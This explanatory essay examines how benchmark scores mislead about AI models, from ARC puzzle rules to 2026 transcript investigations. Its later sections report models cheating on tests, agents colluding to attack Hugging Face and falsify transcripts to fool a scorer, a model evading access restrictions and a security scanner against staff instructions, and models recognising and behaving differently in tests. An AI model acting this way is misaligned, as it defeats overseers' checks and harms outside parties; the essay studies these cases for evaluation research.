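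In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works on the examples and the puzzle's other test grids, presumably because the shapes above hide part of the bottom one, though it would fail if a shape with many gaps lay on top. An evaluator could predict that failure from reading the rule, but would have no reason to expect it after seeing only correct answers.

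The table compares how often the models produced a correct grid with how often they stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was correct. The models could use Python tools. The rule figures for text are calculated from the published breakdown of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model and form of the puzzle | Correct grid | Intended rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, grids as text | 75.6% | 57% |
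| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grids as text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, grids as text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, grids as images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grids as images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, grids as images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3's score overstated how often it had found the intended rule by about 18 points, and Gemini's by about 14. Beger and colleagues conclude that scores on text puzzles can substantially overestimate a model's competence, but this comparison doesn't support that for Claude. Claude gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 19% of the grids it got right, but it also stated the intended rule for about 30% of the grids it got wrong, so the two kinds of mismatch roughly cancelled out.

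With images, the scores understated all three models' ability to find the rules. The models often found the intended rule but misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. An evaluator who saw only o3's score of 29% might conclude that it can't work out such rules, when much of its difficulty was in seeing the grid.

People who attempted the same puzzles got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did with text. Among their correct answers with a rule clear enough to classify, about 9% relied on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% for o3. The comparison covers only correct answers because nobody collected people's rules for the grids they got wrong.

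An unintended rule matters to an evaluator because it can lead to different behaviour on new puzzles, even though, as Beger and colleagues emphasise, it isn't necessarily a mistake. They noticed, for example, that many of the models' rules relied on the digits that stood for colours in the text version, such as a rule that picked out the colour with the highest number. The digits were arbitrary, so a solver who had understood the puzzles should do just as well without them.

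The researchers tested this on GPT-5.2 by replacing the digits with symbols such as ? and #. Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to about 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. This small experiment is a good example of a mixed protocol because the researchers ran a fixed test, read the answers, formed a suspicion and designed a new test that could have proved them wrong. They call the result preliminary. Another possible explanation is that models may handle grids of digits better because they have seen more of them. Either way, an evaluator who knew only the original scores would have overestimated GPT-5.2's performance on the puzzles with symbols.

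The rule a model states is a better guide to the answer it just gave than to what it will do next time. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the rule matched the grid the model had just produced. But when they ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. An evaluator who sees a model state the intended rule once therefore can't assume that it will find that rule again on the next run.

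### More questions about the same rule

An evaluator who doubts that a model has learned a rule can test it on more puzzles that require the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. They tested eight reasoning models with public weights.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It would also have scored about 63% on a benchmark with one randomly chosen grid per puzzle, but only a little over a third of its passes would have been on puzzles where it could solve all ten grids. The score accurately measures success on single grids but greatly overstates the share of rules the model can apply reliably.

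The model may have understood more than a quarter of the rules, because a solver who knew a rule but had a one-in-ten chance of a careless error on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time. The puzzles themselves probably didn't cause most of the failures, since at least one of the models solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. To separate carelessness from a wrong rule, an evaluator would have to check whether the wrong answers had something in common.

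Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, varied the kind of question instead. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, they asked models to do five things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether each of five new examples follows it;
- invent an example of it;
- repair a faulty example; and
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On the standard task of producing the finished grid, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 88% of the puzzles and Kimi K2.5 on 63%. But Claude passed all five of the other tasks on 38% of the puzzles and Kimi on 39%. Anyone who had seen only the standard scores would have expected Claude to be far ahead. Scores inevitably drop somewhat when a model has to pass five tasks instead of one, and most of the models used little reasoning effort, so they could probably score higher. Neither point explains why Claude's lead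 disappeared.

The same study includes the closest match to the proposed experiment's control group. It compared two ways of using five further questions on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. Setting each task once revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for setting a single task five times. The 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 10.5 percentage points.

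The researchers conclude that a fixed budget is better used for variety than for repetition. That conclusion rests on one model and 20 puzzles, and depends heavily on one task, inventing an example. When they left that task out, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

Even a clear advantage would not have settled whether open-ended probing helps. The researchers chose all five tasks in advance, so no answer could influence the next question. They also counted failures without checking whether anyone could then predict the model's behaviour on other puzzles. An evaluator might find more failures by varying the questions and still not know what those failures have in common.

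### Mathematicians' opinions of a model's work

Experts can read a model's reasoning for signs of how it will do on other problems. In Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores analysing o3 mini math reasoning*, mathematicians reviewed how OpenAI's o3-mini-high had worked through difficult problems. In about 66% of cases, they rated it at least 3 out of 5 for its ability to use relevant results from the mathematical literature. They generally found that it could do so even when a problem's author had disguised the required technique. Most also noted that its reasoning was rather informal.

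These opinions can help people decide which tasks to trust the model with, though they don't show whether its benchmark score was too high or too low. Someone who knows that a model often recalls the right theorem but argues loosely has reason to trust it more for suggesting a method than for checking a proof. A score for correct final answers gives no reason to treat the two tasks differently.

A forum post about the same model, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, does argue that people were reading too much into a score. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In early 2025, o3-mini-high scored 20% on it with eight attempts per problem, and 32% with a Python tool. When the post's author tried the model on school competition problems, it did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade. As far as the author knew, it couldn't solve any recent problem from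 the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who took the FrontierMath score as a sign of general mathematical strength would therefore have overestimated the model. This was one person's informal probing, though the author reports that others with a background in mathematics had similar experiences.

Scores can also exaggerate one model's lead over others. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set records on FrontierMath in 2025, with 29% on the three easier tiers and 10% on the hardest. But in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, two professional mathematicians judged it broadly on par with the best available models as a research assistant. Its record scores may have overstated how much more useful it was, or two people may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

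Newer models are far better at mathematics, so these results don't describe what AI can do now. The three cases show that experts who look beyond a score can form a different opinion of a model. Nobody asked the experts to predict which further problems the model would solve, so the cases don't show whether those opinions lead to better predictions.

### From a conversation to a judgment

After an evaluator has probed a model, someone still has to turn the record of prompts and answers into a judgment. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* argues that AI researchers have paid too little attention to this step. In this position paper, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, write an evaluation as

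E: X → Y.

Here X is the evidence that counts, Y is the set of possible judgments, and E is the procedure for turning the evidence into a judgment. In a typical fixed benchmark, X consists of final answers, Y is the range of scores from 0% to 100%, and E checks the answers and averages the results.

When a model works with tools or people, X can include everything that happened along the way, such as the files it opened, the questions it asked, and the mistakes it made and corrected. E is then harder to specify, because someone has to decide which of these matter and how much. For example, two coding agents might both pass a program's tests, one by finding the fault and the other with a fragile patch that nobody could review. They would receive the same score if only the tests counted.

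Xuan and colleagues call an evaluation interactive only if the model's actions affect what it is given next. A conversation with prompts all written beforehand doesn't qualify, however long it is. By this definition, the bookkeeper's questions to her chatbot are interactive and the tasks in the ARC puzzle studies are not.

Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of interactive benchmarks and found that many record the whole interaction but score only whether the model completed its task. Few measure whether a model recovers from mistakes or copes when conditions change. Recording more evidence does little to help an evaluator if the scoring discards it, as averaging did in the sabotage audit.

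Xuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators

- state which evidence counts and which conclusions it can support;
- specify what the model may do, what it can see and when the session ends;
- introduce ambiguity, misleading feedback and partial failures, to see how the model recovers;
- report the outcome, the way the model reached it and the risks it created separately; and
- check whether the conclusions hold with a different judge or a different person on the other side of the conversation.

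An evaluator doing open-ended probing can't follow all of this advice, because she chooses each prompt based on earlier answers and so doesn't know at the start what she will ask. But she can decide beforehand how long to spend, what to record and what form her judgment will take. A list of probabilities for held-out items would work well, because comparing it with the model's answers could show that she was wrong.

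Xuan and colleagues don't propose testing evaluators in this way. The judgments they discuss concern how well the model performed, and an evaluation could follow all their recommendations without enabling anyone to predict what the model will do next. They report no experiment comparing well-designed interactive tests with fixed ones. They accept that fixed tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and recommend interactive tests only where interaction is part of the ability being tested.

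Their warning about depending on one judge or conversation partner suggests adding a third group of evaluators to the proposed experiment, who could read transcripts of the probing sessions without using the model and then make the same predictions. If the readers did as well as those who questioned the model, one skilled investigator could inform a whole team, or a regulator with no access to the model. If the readers did much worse, investigators would need to record more than their prompts and the answers, starting with what they suspected and which suspicions they had ruled out.

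## What have test transcripts shown that the scores did not?

In 2026, AI developers and outside testers published several cases in which reading a model's transcripts, the full records of what it wrote and did during a test, changed their view of what its score meant. The models worked for long periods with tools, so the transcripts contained far more than a list of answers. Because nobody recorded predictions before and after reading, the cases show what the scores had missed more clearly than whether anyone could predict the models better afterwards.

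### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

| How a cheating attempt counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
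| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness, the software that presents the tasks and gives the model its tools.

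An invented example shows why the counting rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a 30% success rate, so the model's time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 70% and makes the time horizon longer than 16 hours. Ignoring the cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only six attempts. In the real test, ignoring them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

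The rule also changes the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure, taken at face value, would put it far ahead of both.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The transcripts showed that one measurement had failed, but METR relied partly on other fixed tests to replace it. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

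A single score would have been inadequate however the attempts with cheating were counted. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Someone deciding whether to give the model a long programming job needs separate estimates of how likely it is to succeed, fail and cheat. Even a measured cheating rate might not apply to that job, because the task and the wording of the prompt can affect how often the model cheats.

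### Correct fixes that failed the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the project's code, and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

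OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- 49 had tests that demanded details the description didn't mention. In one, the tests look for a function with a particular name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
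- 26 had tests that checked for extra features. One description covers a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- 7 had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every bug as described, but failed those 82 problems because of their flaws, would score about 84%. The best published score was already close to that.

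Some models had seen the answers to benchmark problems, which helped them pass flawed tests that should have made them look worse than they are. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced this setting and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Someone who saw only the pass would have thought the model solved the problem from the description.

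OpenAI followed this up by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, in open-ended conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

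The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The benchmark's errors therefore both raise and lower scores, and a reader can't tell from the total whether it is too high or too low.

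### A test that discarded the model's reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

OpenAI was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did on the ARC-AGI-3 games, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its researchers read some of the attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

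OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The explanation also held for a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses on private games. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended in July.

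| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator who understood why GPT-5.6 Sol failed could have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would do better with the adapter. Of the five cases, this is the clearest one in which an explanation drawn from transcripts applied to later results, although OpenAI had already confirmed the explanation on the older model and published no numerical forecast for the new one. The explanation, which nobody could have worked out from the 62.7% alone, might also account for the odd result in the first two rows, since a model that does no hidden reasoning can't lose any between moves.

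Neither score is more correct than the other, because ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Mixing the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the figures in a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW's own launch coverage had also printed. Astra's figure came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

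OpenAI investigated a score that it thought was too low. Developers have much less reason to search transcripts for faults when a score is surprisingly high, so published corrections of this kind probably tend to favour them.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking skill in which an AI agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data as proof that it broke in. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in environments it intended to be separate and closed. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

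METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from the obvious guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

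Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into the programs. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the flags the agents already had would have passed.

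The transcripts also show that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and out of bounds rather than part of their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly took part.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the agents wanted the answers, hiding them better should prevent another attack. If METR is right, similar agents might cause trouble whenever a task is impossible and they don't know how it will be graded, however well the answers are hidden. Researchers could test this by giving agents impossible tasks, telling half of them exactly how the scorer works, and comparing what the two groups do. The investigators couldn't try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. There is good evidence that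 their account describes what the agents wrote, but it hasn't been tested as a way to predict what such agents would do next.

The investigators had so many transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, that they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It described one deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

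The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them while testing ways to fool the scorer. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

An ExploitGym score doesn't show any of this, and it is hard to interpret even as a measure of skill. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports OpenAI's own figures as 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to solve as intended, the highest legitimate score is 60% to 70%, and Astra would have solved about 61% to 71% of the tasks that can be solved as intended. This calculation assumes that OpenAI used the full set of tasks and that every success was legitimate. The scorer can't confirm that the successes were legitimate because it checks only the flag.

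### Behaviour that earlier tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

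In one case, staff told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The experiment was part of a public competition whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing when a security scanner blocked it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time would miss where the sequence was leading.

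A short test would probably have missed this behaviour too, because a model that needs an hour to get round a restriction appears to comply with it in a ten-minute test. OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reads whole sessions and can stop them. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests that a fixed test can predict behaviour if it resembles the situations that cause trouble. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, so outsiders can't judge how well the tests predicted behaviour.

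OpenAI used the same approach again after July. Its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* mentions an evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is setting itself up for a serious failure later. His objection is strongest when the developer trains the model on every known incident, because good results may then mean only that the model has learned to behave well in those situations. A developer could check this by keeping some incidents out of training. With 20 incidents, for example, it could train on 15 and record predictions of the model's behaviour in the other five, preferably incidents of a different kind.

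### Would better scoring be enough?

On one view, better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem that these cases reveal. They can avoid memorised questions and faulty tests, but even a flawless benchmark yields a score that leaves out the conditions that produced it and the reasons for the model's behaviour. If the agents in July had fooled the scorer, for example, a perfect result on ExploitGym would have hidden a serious break-in. People who hold this view want to keep benchmarks and add methods from the social sciences, such as detailed interviews with users and studies of which conditions lead to which outcomes, and why.

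Supporters of the opposing view argue that evaluators need better fixed measures of behaviour. They would put every model through the same realistic simulated situations, have another model check the transcripts against a precise definition of the behaviour, and report how often it occurred. They would also publish the transcripts so that others could notice behaviour the designers had missed and propose ways to measure it. They accept that no fixed set of tests will cover everything, and expect to keep revising theirs.

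The five cases give some support to each side.

| Case | How to improve the fixed test | What might still be unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Report honest successes, failures and cheating separately | Whether the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on |
| SWE-bench Verified | Correct the tests and use unpublished problems | Which other faults the model can't fix |
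| ARC-AGI-3 | Name the harness beside every score | Which harness is closest to a customer's own software |
| ExploitGym | Remove impossible tasks and count actions outside the task | Why the agents left their task |
| OpenAI's internal use | Run longer tests based on known incidents | Failures that nobody has seen yet |

The middle column shows that numbers can convey context, so the charge of a category error goes too far if it denies this. A benchmark can report a cheating rate or a count of forbidden actions as easily as a success rate. METR's standard time horizon already depends on a person or program checking for cheating. An evaluator with such figures for several harnesses and kinds of task would know a good deal about the conditions under which a model misbehaves.

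But people know to make these improvements only because somebody read the transcripts or something went wrong. OpenAI's researchers had no particular reason to measure the effect of discarding the model's reasoning until they looked at the ARC-AGI-3 attempts. Reading is better for finding behaviour that nobody has thought of counting, and once the behaviour is known, fixed measures are better for finding out how common it is. Reading can also suggest why the behaviour occurs, but evaluators then have to test that explanation on new cases.

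None of the five cases shows how often reading transcripts changes what evaluators conclude from a score. The cases became public because a result was surprising or an incident was serious, and laboratories have little reason to publish when transcripts show what they expected. Researchers could estimate the rate by choosing evaluations at random, writing down what they conclude from each score, and then reading the transcripts to see how many conclusions change. If they also recorded predictions for further tests before and after reading, they would learn whether the new conclusions were better.

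### When the model can tell it is being tested

Whether they improve the scoring or read transcripts more closely, evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. This may not be true if the model can recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. It might also hide an ability or look for ways to cheat.

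*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including programming sessions and ordinary chats. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user had a real need or was checking the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

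These figures depend on the wording of the questions. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two sets of work tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but nearly always did when asked where the transcript came from. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on their suspicions. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

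Even so, a simple calculation shows what recognition could do to a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real cases of some kind, recognises a share r of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. If it otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

misbehaviour rate in tests = m × (1 − r).

If m is 5% and r is 90%, the model will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will see about five failures instead of 50. Running more tests will only make her more certain of the wrong figure. A prediction evaluation wouldn't reveal the error either, since she could predict the model's behaviour in further tests almost perfectly and still underestimate its misbehaviour in real use by a factor of ten.

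Open-ended probing has the same weakness. A model may also suspect a test when it faces a long series of pointed questions or a scenario in which misconduct is unusually easy, even if the prompts are new and look more natural than a published benchmark. One of the saboteurs in Bowman's audit suspected a test and behaved well.

Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning will sometimes find it written there that the model suspected a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of certain tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of runs, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

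METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment fairly obvious. This reassured the testers, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. They might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to avoid detection. They think outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to determine this before a model's release.

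Real use offers evidence that doesn't depend on a convincing test. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. The situation is realistic, but Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier replies still affected whether readers took the conversation for real use. The other option is to watch the model at work, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, which can reveal behaviour the tests missed, but only after it has happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but by then other people in the competition had seen them and used the method in their own entries.
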